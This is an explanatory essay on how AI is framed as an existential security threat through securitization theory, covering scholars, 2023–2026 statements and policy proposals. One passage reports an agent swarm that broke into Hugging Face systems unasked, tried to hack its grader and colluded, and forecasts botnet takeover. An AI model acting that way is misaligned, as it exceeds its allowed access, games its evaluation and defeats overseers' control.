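# How AI is framed as an existential security threat, and whose survival is said to be at stake

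## How an issue becomes a matter of survival

An existential security framing presents a problem as a threat to something's survival, which must be dealt with before other business. Many public arguments about artificial intelligence (AI) use this framing. The thing said to be in danger may be the human species, a state that could lose its independence to a rival with better AI, people's livelihoods, or the rights and institutions that hold a society together. Scholars of international relations call it the *referent object*. Since the end of the Cold War, they have studied how claims about its survival can move an issue out of ordinary politics, with its open debate, legislation and trade-offs among competing goals. They call this process *securitization*.

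The idea came from a peace research institute in Copenhagen. According to Baele and Thomson's textbook chapter *Securitization Theory*, security scholars in the late 1980s disagreed about whether their field covered only military force or also poverty, migration and the environment. Barry Buzan had sorted insecurity into five sectors: military, political, societal, economic and environmental. His colleague Ole Wæver saw merit in this but thought nobody had explained how an issue in any of these sectors comes to be seen as a security problem. He sketched an answer in a 1989 working paper, refined it in a 1995 chapter, and then developed it into a full theory with Buzan and Jaap de Wilde in the book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Other scholars call the group the Copenhagen School.

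### Security as a speech act

In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), Wæver rejects two assumptions that he finds in most writing on security: that security exists before anyone talks about it, and that more of it is always better. He draws instead on the philosopher J. L. Austin's observation that some sentences perform an action rather than describe one. People who say "I do" at their wedding, for example, are getting married by saying it. Wæver argues that the word "security" works the same way. When a representative of the state calls a development a security problem, the speaker moves it into a special category and claims a right to use whatever means will block it.

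The word "security" has this force because of its history. For Wæver, a security problem is one that could undercut a state's political order and so "alter the premises for all other questions". A government that has lost its sovereignty can no longer decide anything about schools or taxes, so threats to sovereignty have to come first. He takes this pattern from Clausewitz's account of war. Going to war is a political decision, but once the fighting starts, each side has reason to use everything it has, because the loser must submit. Economic or political dangers can take on the same structure without any military threat. This idea of security is much narrower than the everyday sense of being safe, and Wæver wants to keep it narrow. He argues that if every human need counted as a security matter, the concept would cover the whole political agenda.

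### The steps of a securitizing move

In the 1998 book, a *securitizing actor* declares that something threatens the survival of a *referent object* and calls for *extraordinary measures*, meaning actions that people would not accept under the usual rules. An *audience* then agrees or refuses. Until the audience agrees, the declaration is only an attempt, called a *securitizing move*.

According to *Securitisation Theory* (Eroukhmanoff, 2018), a speaker who presents an issue as a matter of survival has to name an urgent threat, describe a point of no return past which every other concern would be irrelevant, and offer a way out that goes beyond normal procedure. Eroukhmanoff finds this pattern in the House of Commons on 2 December 2015, when Prime Minister David Cameron asked for military action in Syria. Cameron called the Islamic State group a fundamental threat, told members not to wait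 any longer, and said the question was how best to fight terrorism, not whether to. President François Hollande had gone further after the Paris attacks of 13 November, declaring France at war and announcing border controls and a state of emergency. French security forces gained controversial domestic powers in the following months, and Eroukhmanoff counts the case as a successful securitization.

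To illustrate the parts, suppose a prime minister tells Parliament: "Our rival's AI will soon be able to shut this country down. Unless you let the government take over the AI laboratories this month, there will be no country left to govern."

| Element | In the invented sentence |
|---|---|
| Securitizing actor | The prime minister |
| Threat | The rival's AI |
| Referent object | The country, as a state that governs itself |
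| Audience | Parliament |
| Extraordinary measures | A government takeover of private laboratories within a month |

The deadline makes the threat urgent, and "no country left to govern" is the point of no return. If Parliament rejects the proposal, the prime minister has made a securitizing move but has not securitized AI. If Parliament agrees, the government gains powers over private companies that it did not have before.

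Securitizing actors can include more than presidents and prime ministers. Baele and Thomson quote the 1998 book's list of possible actors, which includes bureaucracies, lobbyists and pressure groups. Eroukhmanoff uses the term "functional actors" for others, such as the media, academics and think tanks, who shape how a threat is presented but lack the power to move the issue above politics themselves. The head of an AI company who testifies about extinction has expert standing but no power to declare an emergency. Whether that person is a securitizing or a functional actor depends on whether the testimony demands exceptional action or only describes a danger.

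Referent objects also vary, but according to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), a reference article that quotes the 1998 book at length, each must have "a legitimate claim to survival". The object may be sovereignty or a form of government in the political sector, a whole economy or one industry in the economic sector, and a nation or a religious community in the societal sector. A speaker therefore has to persuade people both that the object is in danger and that it deserves to survive. Few people would dispute that humanity or their own country deserves to survive, but it is harder to persuade them that an occupation does when machines can now do the work more cheaply.

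### What helps a move succeed

The theory places every issue on a range from non-political to politicized to securitized. Governments and the public leave non-political issues alone. An issue is politicized once it attracts public attention and government decisions, and people argue over it under the normal rules. It becomes securitized when an audience accepts that it is a matter of survival to which those rules need not apply. An issue can also move back from emergency treatment into ordinary politics, which is called *desecuritization*. Wæver generally prefers this move and sums it up as "less security, more politics".

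Moving an issue up the range takes more than the right words. The helpful conditions Baele and Thomson list include a favourable setting and a legitimate speaker. Wæver adds that the speaker needs the means to block the danger, such as an army or a police force that will follow orders. The kind of danger also matters. Following Buzan, Wæver suggests that military threats historically took priority because they arrived fast and provoked outrage at unfair play. He also observes that security has conventionally been about a contest of wills, in which one side tries to override the sovereignty of another. Pollution has no will behind it, which is one reason he finds "environmental security" an awkward phrase.

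By that reasoning some claims about AI should be easier to securitize than others. A hostile government that builds AI weapons has intentions, and people know what to feel about it. An accident in a laboratory, or a slow loss of control over systems that nobody meant to make dangerous, lacks an enemy. (Some people who warn about AI do credit the systems themselves with goals, which brings the claim closer to the familiar pattern.)

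An appeal to survival can also fail where it has worked for decades. Wæver developed his account from Cold War Europe, where communist governments treated almost any contact between their societies and the West as a threat to the state that justified repression. In 1989 this stopped working. Economic failure had weakened the governments' claims, but they had long survived without legitimacy. On Wæver's reading, this time the elites themselves had lost confidence, and when the crisis came nobody was willing to call the others to order. He admits that he had written about the possibility of failure earlier that year without foreseeing what was coming. The episode also explains why speakers do not present every issue as a matter of survival, because they lose authority if the appeal goes unanswered.

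### Whether the threat is real

Calling an issue securitized describes how people treat it, whether or not the danger is real. Wæver is describing what puts an issue into a political category, though some of his phrasing can be read differently, such as his remark that "something is a security problem when the elites declare it to be so". A government can put a real danger in that category as easily as an imaginary one. Eroukhmanoff says this directly about her own case, noting that scholars who call the Islamic State group securitized do not deny that it exists or that it organized attacks in Europe.

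The alarm a threat causes can be far out of proportion to the harm it does. Critical Legal Thinking contrasts road accidents, which kill many more people each year than terrorism and which societies accept as a given, with the wars and surveillance programmes that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. *Emergency measures*, a study of terrorism and climate change on the security agenda, finds it puzzling that terrorism gets higher priority, given the mounting damage from a changing climate and the comparatively few lives lost to Islamist terrorism. Both comparisons show that the acceptance or rejection of an emergency claim is poor evidence of the size of a danger, though neither shows that terrorism is harmless. Warnings about AI could therefore be right even if the public ignores them, or wrong even if a legislature passes emergency powers in response.

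Some writers want a standard for judging when securitization is right. *When is securitization morally required* argues that any duty to securitize must rest on the available evidence, not on what leaders believe, and that it arises only after ordinary measures have been put in place and less harmful options considered. This moral test is an addition to the theory and is separate from the question of whether an audience has accepted a claim.

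### Existential threats and existential risks

Debates about AI use the word "existential" in two senses. In securitization theory, an *existential threat* is a threat to the survival of any referent object, which may be a state, a language community or a species of bird. An *existential risk* concerns only humanity. *Existential security* (Hobson and Corry, 2023) traces that term to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who used it in the early 2000s for hazards that could cause the premature extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically destroy its potential for a desirable future.

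Research on existential risk and research on securitization differ most obviously in scale, but they also differ in how they treat claims about threats. Scholars of existential risk, as Hobson and Corry describe them, mostly treat risks as facts that are hard to measure but exist whatever anyone says about them. Scholars of securitization study how people talk about threats. A minister can call foreign control of computer chips an existential threat to the nation without predicting anyone's extinction. A researcher who estimates the probability that AI will kill everyone is not necessarily making a securitizing move, because an estimate need not come with a demand for exceptional action. Both vocabularies are now used in government. Hobson and Corry point to the meetings that Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, held with AI industry leaders in 2023 to discuss existential risks. Officials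 who hear that phrase already use "existential" when they talk about threats to the state.

The word "risk" causes further confusion. Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, distinguishes threats from risks by their place in a causal chain. A threat directly causes harm and is met with defence, while a risk is a condition that makes harm possible and is met with precaution and long-term management. Corry coins "riskification" for turning an issue into a question of risk, and argues that it is a distinct kind of politics with its own advantages and dangers, rather than a weaker form of securitization.

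The invented prime minister used a threat-based framing, with a rival, an attack and a deadline. A risk-based framing of AI might be, "Companies are competing to build systems whose behaviour nobody can check, and every year of this makes a disaster more likely." This framing has no enemy, and the fitting response would be testing, licensing and inspection, with no obvious end date. An *existential* risk can be framed either way. For example, someone who says that the next large model will kill everyone unless governments shut down the laboratories today is describing an existential risk in Bostrom's sense and using a threat-based framing in Corry's.

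The language of risk can justify measures as extreme as those justified by the language of threat. Conditions for possible harm exist nearly everywhere, so a government that met all of them with emergency powers would always have a reason to use those powers. Hobson and Corry warn of this outcome when people treat risks the way security politics has treated threats. Their example is Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", in which the chance that some future technology could devastate civilization leads to proposals for planet-wide surveillance. Corry's distinction thus leaves open a mixed case, in which governments respond to a diffuse risk as they would to an attack.

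### Why states outlast humanity as referent objects

The Copenhagen School's early work concentrated on mid-sized groups, mostly states. Buzan and Wæver (2009), in *Macrosecuritization and security constellations*, give two reasons. Such groups can easily present one another as threats, and it is difficult to find an audience for claims about the survival of a single individual or of the whole international system. Too few people are affected by one individual's survival to make a government act. Although the survival of humanity concerns everyone, humanity has no outside group to define itself against and no assembly that can respond on its behalf.

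Wæver's 1995 chapter adds the force of habit to these. National security has established practices and a long debate about what it requires, whereas "global security", in his view, had no literature or tradition of its own and was defined by contrast with national security. His point about literature is now dated, since existential risk has become a small but growing field with research centres and wealthy donors. His point about practice has held up better, because states have ministries, budgets and armed forces to protect them, and a warning addressed to a state reaches someone responsible for handling it.

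Buzan and Wæver did not rule out success for larger claims. They thought that earlier work had neglected the level between the state and the world system, and they introduced the term *macrosecuritization* for securitization at that level, where the referent object is a civilization, an alliance or all of humanity. The task is very different for each of these. An alliance, for example, can have an enemy, as the Western powers had in the Cold War, and its members can meet and vote.

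It is much harder to present AI as a threat to humanity than as a threat to one country. If the prime minister in the invented sentence says that AI will destroy the human species and not just the country, the rival is no longer the threat but one of the parties that must agree to the plan. Persuading a national parliament is no longer enough either, because taking over the laboratories in one country leaves those elsewhere running. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, find that none of the many attempts to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has succeeded so far. They add that existing studies explain these failures poorly, in part because researchers have neglected unsuccessful cases in general. Two issues are a small sample, and neither is much like AI economically. Still, no one disputes that nuclear weapons can destroy cities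 within an hour, so a lack of vivid danger cannot fully explain the failures.

Nathan Sears adapted the theory into a framework of "existential security" for humanity. In reply, Hobson and Corry question that goal, asking who gets to speak for humanity and decide what protects it. They fear that powerful states would pursue their own interests in humanity's name.

### Who has to agree

Judging that a securitizing move failed requires a way to tell when one has succeeded, and this is where the theory is weakest. The 1998 book makes acceptance by an audience essential but gives little guidance on who the audience is or how to recognize its acceptance. *'Securitization' revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2016) collects the criticisms. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde require only that a claim gain enough resonance to make it possible to justify emergency measures, and they do not explain how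 to measure resonance. Jackson proposed using a change in policy as the sign of success, but policies change by degrees, and it is unclear how large a change would count.

There is usually more than one audience. The same review describes a proposal by Salter to separate popular, elite, technocratic and scientific settings, each with its own expectations. In Paul Roe's study of the British decision to invade Iraq in 2003, Prime Minister Tony Blair did not win the moral support of the public, but he secured formal agreement from Parliament, and the invasion went ahead. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka suggest looking for the "enabling audience", the one whose consent empowers somebody to act. For AI, that could be a legislature or a few allied governments rather than the public, in which case an opinion poll would reveal little about whether the claim had succeeded.

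The practical difficulty reflects a disagreement over what kind of theory securitization is. Wæver's wedding-vow model implies that the utterance itself is the act, which makes the audience almost redundant. Another view is that securitization is a negotiation, which the words only open and the audience's acceptance decides. Thierry Balzacq took this second view in 2005 and, as Baele and Thomson report, described securitization as a "situated interactive activity" that depends on context and on the relative power of those involved. Vuori sides with Wæver and argues that scholars can take context seriously without giving up the speech act, an approach that also keeps responsibility on the people who choose to speak of security. Balzacq's version is more useful for AI, because a statement that extinction is possible can draw signatures from prominent people without changing any law, and that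 outcome would be hard to describe with Wæver's model.

### Emergencies and routines

Everything so far assumes that somebody makes a claim out loud. Lene Hansen objected that this leaves out people who cannot safely speak. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka cite her work on honour killings, in which silence keeps women insecure more effectively than any speech could. The objection applies wherever people in danger have no platform to say so.

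Scholars grouped as the Paris School raise a broader doubt. They study the daily work of police, border guards, customs officers and intelligence services. These professionals compete over who best understands a threat and how to remedy it, but they share many beliefs about their job, and their habits can turn an issue into a security matter without any dramatic speech. Croft, in *European non-traditional security theory*, names Didier Bigo and Jef Huysmans as the main promoters of this approach, which he calls insecuritization theory and treats as a separate theory alongside the Copenhagen account. Migration is the standard example. Baele and Thomson mention border fences, the linking of security databases with ones built for other purposes, and the creation of specialist institutions. Such practices put security measures in place directly and also lead the public to see migrants as a danger.

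Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka think researchers can study speech and routine together, and many already do. The choice of account still affects what a researcher would look for in the case of AI. Under the Copenhagen account, a researcher reads speeches and counts votes; the Paris account would add export licences, the vetting of foreign students and the contracts between AI companies and defence ministries. A government could put all of those measures in place over several years without a leader ever declaring that the nation's survival depended on AI, and an observer who waited for the declaration would date the change too late or miss it.

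## Humanity as what is threatened

Many of the researchers and executives who warn about AI say that it endangers everyone at once, which makes all of humanity the referent object. They see the technology as the threat, either because people could lose control of it or because it could give a few people the means to do catastrophic harm. In May 2023, a San Francisco charity published this claim as a single sentence on its website. By September 2026, the heads of two leading AI companies were making it to the United Nations Security Council.

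### Why everyone would share the danger

The argument starts from how companies build AI models. Engineers train a huge network of adjustable numbers on data and reward the outputs they want, rather than writing the model's behaviour line by line. The finished model therefore has skills and tendencies that nobody specified and nobody can simply read off the numbers. Researchers call a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its makers intended *misalignment*. It is a nuisance in a weak model. It would be more dangerous in a model that could plan, deceive and break into computers better than its makers, because almost any goal is easier to reach if nobody can switch the system off or correct it. If people lost control of such a system, they might not get a chance to try again.

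For years, the case that AI threatens humanity was mostly reasoning about future machines. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, gives two reasons for now treating the threat as urgent. First, he writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI, which the field calls recursive self-improvement. The second reason is an incident that July, when a swarm of AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Nobody had asked the agents to attack those targets. They also tried to hack the program that was grading them, and some sacrificed themselves for the group's success. Amodei thinks that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, no better aligned,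 could take over the internet through a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

The incident is good evidence for part of the argument because it actually happened and involved agents working together against outsiders in pursuit of an unwanted goal. It is much weaker evidence of a threat to human survival. Nobody was hurt, the economic damage was minimal by Amodei's account, and even his forecast for the following year is about money. Whether such incidents could come to threaten humanity's survival depends on how fast capabilities grow and whether control improves at the same rate, and one incident cannot settle either question.

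Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI pioneer who co-chairs a UN scientific panel on the technology, gave the Security Council a reason to treat humanity, rather than each country separately, as the referent object. According to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, he told members that they faced a threat "that none can contain alone" and that does not respect borders. Competition adds to the problem, because a company or country that slows down by itself loses ground to the others and is still exposed, like everyone else, to whatever they build.

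Whose survival is at stake depends largely on whether the first to build a very powerful AI system could control it. A builder in control would hold a formidable weapon, and its rivals would have reason to fear it as states have always feared one another. But if the builder could not control the system, winning the race would endanger everyone, including the winner. Those who speak of humanity as the referent object think this loss of control is likely enough to plan for.

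### From a global priority to a prohibition

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a statement signed by leading scientists and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It declared that reducing the "risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories made clear that humanity was threatened, but they named no cause and asked for no particular measure. In the terms of securitization theory, they identified a danger and a referent object but proposed no exceptional action. That omission probably helps explain the breadth of the list, because people who disagreed about regulation could all sign.

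The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, produced more specific requests. At Ditchley Park in England in October 2023, the participants asked governments to require registration of the most capable models and to set red lines that would trigger an immediate shutdown if crossed. In Beijing in March 2024, they listed the red lines: no system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help to build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks or deceive its makers. In Venice that September, they warned that loss of control or malicious use could be catastrophic for all of humanity, and proposed emergency agreements between states, safety guarantees from developers and research on verification. Most of these proposals are risk-based and call for standing precautions, but the immediate shutdown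 is an emergency measure that would apply only if a system crossed a red line.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, gathered signatures for a ban on developing *superintelligence*, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at nearly every mental task. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that development could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Signatories were less precise about what was in danger, listing economic obsolescence, lost freedom, lost dignity, national security and possible extinction together. A worldwide ban on a line of research is extraordinary by most standards, but the two conditions for lifting it come from ordinary politics, and they give the public a veto that emergency claims seldom allow.

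Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, take the most severe position. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that present methods cannot reliably instil any chosen goal, so a superintelligence built with them would pursue goals its makers never intended. In their view, it would kill people without needing to hate them, because it would use the planet's energy and materials for its own ends and win any struggle over them. They therefore want a treaty that halts the work everywhere and puts large collections of AI chips under supervision, with states prepared as a last resort to destroy a data centre that breaks the rules.

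This is a threat-based framing in Corry's sense, though it lacks the usual human enemy. Its weakness is its certainty. The premises about training are plausible, and the Hugging Face incident fits them, but the conclusion that everyone dies requires every step to hold, including the claim that no partial success at alignment would be enough. A defender of the argument could answer that a much lower probability would still justify a halt, but that argument from risk would have to weigh the danger against the downsides of halting, which certainty makes unnecessary.

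### Buying time

The statements of 2026 came mostly from people inside the companies and made more modest requests than earlier statements. In July, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They present human control as what is threatened and do not mention extinction. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing progress, so that it can be slowed if necessary.

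Some news coverage blurred the distinction between being able to slow AI development and actually slowing it. CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reported that the signatories had urged Washington to slow development, whereas The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that they had asked for neither a stop nor a pause. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who believes that AI may kill everyone, praises the letter's drafting. He thinks it won so many signatures partly because it did not spell out the full existential threat, which let people sign without endorsing any particular view of it.

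The signatories' comments show that people with different views signed the same text. Leo Gao of OpenAI describes a deadly race and writes, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." His colleague Joshua Achiam, according to The Decoder, does not know what form the tools should take and hopes they will not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned approach is better than a panicked one. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI progress*, Shantanu Jain of OpenAI contrasts the interest of individual companies and countries in going as fast as they can with humanity's interest in a future that does not "arrive all at once". Because one threat-based comment and several risk-based ones accompany the same request, the number of signatures cannot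 show how many people accept that survival is at stake.

Amodei signed the letter and in September went further. He now wants companies to improve their models more slowly, though he insists that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Under his three-step plan, outside evaluators would work inside each company with employee-like access, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He had dismissed a pause in 2023 because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. He writes that studying the alignment of the models of that period would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from, and he believes that an extra year or two of work on them could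 greatly reduce the danger.

The dangers he lists are loss of control, cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and economic disruption, so the essay is mainly risk-based. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes an earlier essay, from January, in which he wrote in broader terms, expecting a turbulent passage that would "test who we are as a species".

Amodei's disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares is clear in his follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November. He rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster and argues that developers and governments can make the risks very small by their choices. He proposes laws on risk assessment, auditing, embedded evaluators, pacing, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks that authoritarian states must not develop advanced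 AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe AI is possible.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, his December reply, Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts that safe AI is possible but does not argue for it. He also asks whether Amodei would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. The question is useful because it separates two positions. If Amodei would favour the pause, the obstacle is getting other states to join, which diplomacy could in principle achieve. If he would not, he is judging that the benefits of proceeding outweigh the remaining danger to everyone, and he would need to defend that judgment to the people who bear the danger.

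### Alarm and remedy at the Security Council

On 23 September 2026, Amodei told the UN Security Council that AI, if badly managed, could be a risk to humanity as a whole. He called it "the most important global security issue facing the world today" (Legit.ng, *AI CEOs warn UN council of dangers posed by unchecked artificial intelligence*, 2026). Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, warned the Council that humans could lose control of the future to AI (WAM, *AI leaders urge UN safeguards to maintain human control over advanced systems*, 2026). Bengio called the dangers "real and imminent".

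Speakers who use such words usually go on to ask for exceptional powers, but Amodei asked for arrangements like those diplomats negotiate for chemicals and aircraft without declaring an emergency. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) lists his requests: agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better evaluation and verification, and international reporting of serious incidents. The two leading companies' spokesmen thus described a threat to the species but proposed ordinary risk management. They may think careful management will work, or they may have asked for what governments might grant. The United States told the same meeting that it opposed a global regulatory body, which is not among Amodei's listed requests, and that international cooperation should focus on sharing best practices.

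### Dignity without extinction

Pope Leo XIV frames the concern for humanity differently. He signed the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, a letter of papal teaching for the Catholic Church and, as is often the case with encyclicals, for the wider public, on 15 May 2026. That was the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII responded to the industrial revolution and the condition of workers. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) describes its subject as safeguarding "the human person in the time of Artificial Intelligence". In *Frontier Panic*, a hostile account by a geographer, Wakefield (2026) reads the letter as a warning about human dignity, in which a proud intelligence builds its own tower of Babel and exceeds its proper limits.

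The referent object here is the person rather than the species. The distinction matters for policy because people can lose their dignity while the species remains healthy. An AI that obeyed its owners perfectly would satisfy someone who fears only loss of control, but it could still treat people as material for processing, or employers and governments could use it to do so. Altman touched on this concern at the Security Council when he said that AI should not turn people into cogs in a machine and that there are things it should not automate.

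Dignity fits the pattern of a securitizing move less easily than survival does. A society can lose it one workplace or hospital at a time, so a speaker has trouble pointing to a moment after which nothing else matters. There is also no technical test for whether dignity is safe, as there might be for a model's ability to copy itself. *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), a report on the launch by the Vatican's Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, nevertheless uses the language of war in its headline, "Artificial intelligence needs to be disarmed". The headline calls for disarmament, a measure against threats, in response to a harm that has no attacker and no specific date.

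### Existential security as a policy

None of these speakers offers a general account of what it would mean to run security policy on behalf of the species. Sears (2020), in *Existential security: towards a security framework for the survival of humanity*, tried to supply one for all dangers of human origin that could bring down civilization or end the species, including AI. He compared his framework with the older ones of national security and human security. Human security, which the United Nations promoted in the 1990s, means that individual people are safe from want and fear, whatever the condition of their state. The last column of the table follows Sears, and the other two give the usual meanings of national and human security.

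| | National security | Human security | Existential security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referent object | The state | Individual people | Humankind |
| Main dangers | Attack or coercion by other states | Hunger, disease, violence, repression | Human-made dangers to civilization or the species |
| Means | Armed forces, alliances, deterrence | Development, aid, legal rights | Broad capabilities, mutual restraint, resilience |
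| Who acts | National governments | Governments, UN agencies, charities | States and global political institutions |
| Time span | Years or decades, as rivals arm | A person's lifetime | Many generations |

The means differ because the referent object differs. A state can deter an enemy by threatening to hurt it, but humanity has nobody outside itself to deter. The remaining options are for those who might cause the danger to hold back together, and for societies to become better at absorbing shocks. Both ideas appear in the 2026 debate. Pacing is a form of mutual restraint, and Altman told an interviewer in July that slower development would give society time "to harden around these new capability levels".

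National security planners can accept a small yearly chance of disaster if it gives them an advantage over a rival, but that chance adds up over many generations. If the risk is one in a thousand each year and the years are independent, the chance of avoiding disaster for two centuries is about 82 per cent (0.999^200). Protecting future generations therefore requires lowering the yearly risk and keeping it low, which no single emergency response can do.

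Sears's framework does not fully fit AI because it was meant for dangers that arise from human behaviour, where those who cause the danger can also agree to stop. An AI system that had escaped control could not take part in mutual restraint. Almost all the proposals therefore focus on the people who build AI and on the period before any escape. Although the speakers name AI as the threat, every rule they want would bind companies, engineers and governments.

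### Who humanity is and who acts for it

Hobson and Corry welcome Sears's attempt to bring security theory to these dangers but question its foundations, beginning with the word "humanity". Empires that claimed to act for civilization often excluded some people from humanity, classing them as savages who belonged to nature, and committed violence in humanity's name. Treating humanity as a single group also hides the fact that some people are much more exposed to catastrophe than others, and that a few do far more than the rest to create the danger. Saying that "we" have built something we cannot control spreads the responsibility over billions of people who had no part in building it.

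The best reply is that people can share a danger without sharing an identity. If a pathogen or an AI system could kill everyone, we don't need to define what is essentially human to see that everyone has an interest in stopping it. This reply works well for extinction, but less well when the referent object also includes dignity, human potential or a desirable future. These mean different things to different people, and whoever defines them for everyone is taking a side. Hobson and Corry's first objection therefore has more force against the encyclical or Bostrom's definition of existential risk than against the 2023 statement on extinction.

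Hobson and Corry's next objection concerns the idea of security itself. They quote Sears as holding that its logic is "unchanged by variation in its empirical content", so that protecting humanity works like protecting a state on a larger scale. They doubt this. Security practice developed alongside sovereign states after the Second World War, and they fear that extending it to humanity will carry over its old habits, including reliance on an authority that decides when the rules no longer apply. No world state exists to make that decision, so it would fall to the strongest states and their experts.

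Amodei's plan gives some grounds for this worry, because it lists coordination among democracies ahead of coordination with authoritarian governments, though he writes that the steps need not come strictly in order. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he backs restrictions on sending advanced chips to China, so that Beijing cannot overtake the United States during a slowdown. Four months earlier, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) had said that America and its allies must stay ahead. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newsletter writer Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which described the essay as an attempt to preserve American hegemony and shut China out of global AI governance. The newspaper has its own interests, but a rival power still read a plan to protect everyone as a plan to protect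 the United States, and a measure that needs the rival's consent can fail for that reason alone.

Defenders of the plan can fairly say that coordination has to begin somewhere and that the leading country has more to give up in a bargain, but this still leaves the leader setting the terms. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that if the danger is as large as Amodei describes, the authority to certify and restrict the most dangerous systems should lie with a body whose legitimacy reaches beyond any one coalition, and the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks should have a central role in setting the standards. Altman conceded part of the point at the Security Council, warning that anyone who claims to be the sole trustworthy steward of AI could use that belief "to justify almost anything else".

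Wakefield makes the more radical charge that anyone who announces a catastrophe is already claiming a right to govern. She compares AI safety with the climate politics of the 2010s, when, she argues, experts set thresholds, forbade crossing them, and gained moral authority by judging how close others might come. She would rather see open experiment with the freest models available. Experts do face the temptation she describes, and she accepts that AI safety builds on real risks. But a threshold may mark a real danger even if setting it raises an expert's standing. Her essay offers no method for telling which thresholds mark real dangers, which is a separate question from why companies set them.

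### Whose idea of catastrophe

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) raise the question of representation from within the study of existential risk. They argue that a "techno-utopian approach" has dominated the field since Bostrom's first papers, and they break it down into three beliefs. *Transhumanism* holds that there is value in moving beyond present human biology. *Total utilitarianism* holds that the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being, no matter whose it is. *Strong longtermism* holds that the far-future effects of what people do today can matter more than anything else about it. Together, these beliefs imply that losing a vast future would be the worst thing that could happen, and they can imply a duty to take exceptional action to prevent it.

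Few people hold all three views. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which 23.6 per cent of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the broader family to which utilitarianism belongs, and a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association in which nine in ten respondents were men. The figures are old and are weak evidence of what the public thinks, which Cremer and Kemp acknowledge when they call for more research on what people want from the far future. Their best evidence comes from the definition of existential catastrophe, one version of which includes any permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", the highest feasible control over nature. Under that version, it would be an existential catastrophe if humanity lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without much new technology, just as it would be if humanity died in a nuclear war next year.

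If superintelligence is needed for technological maturity, then a permanent ban on it would itself be an existential catastrophe under that definition, a consequence the public statements do not mention. The same premise could support emergency measures either to stop AI or to build it. Cremer and Kemp recommend studying how humanity might die out separately from the ethics of what its future should contain, which would remove this difficulty.

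This criticism applies less to the statements described above than it first appears. The 2023 statement, the Dialogues and the 2026 letter do not rest on the value of people who may live in a million years. People alive now have reason enough to object to being killed or losing control of their future, and a Catholic, a Confucian and a utilitarian can all agree on that. The criticism of who decides does apply. The July letter came from employees of the companies building the systems, and the field's researchers cluster in a few elite universities and the San Francisco Bay Area, with disproportionate support from very rich donors. Cremer and Kemp argue that it is dangerous to give so small a group privileged influence over the fate of the species, though they do not claim that this makes the researchers wrong. They want the public to help judge both the risks and the remedies.

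*Response risk* is the chance that measures against a catastrophe do net harm or add to some other catastrophic danger. Any proposal made in humanity's name has to be weighed against this risk.

### The vulnerable world

The "vulnerable world hypothesis", from Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper, is the hardest test of the framing because its premises are reasonable but lead to measures that most people would refuse. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it. If physics had allowed anyone to make a nuclear weapon at home from common materials, he argues, a few people among billions would have used one, and cities could not have lasted.

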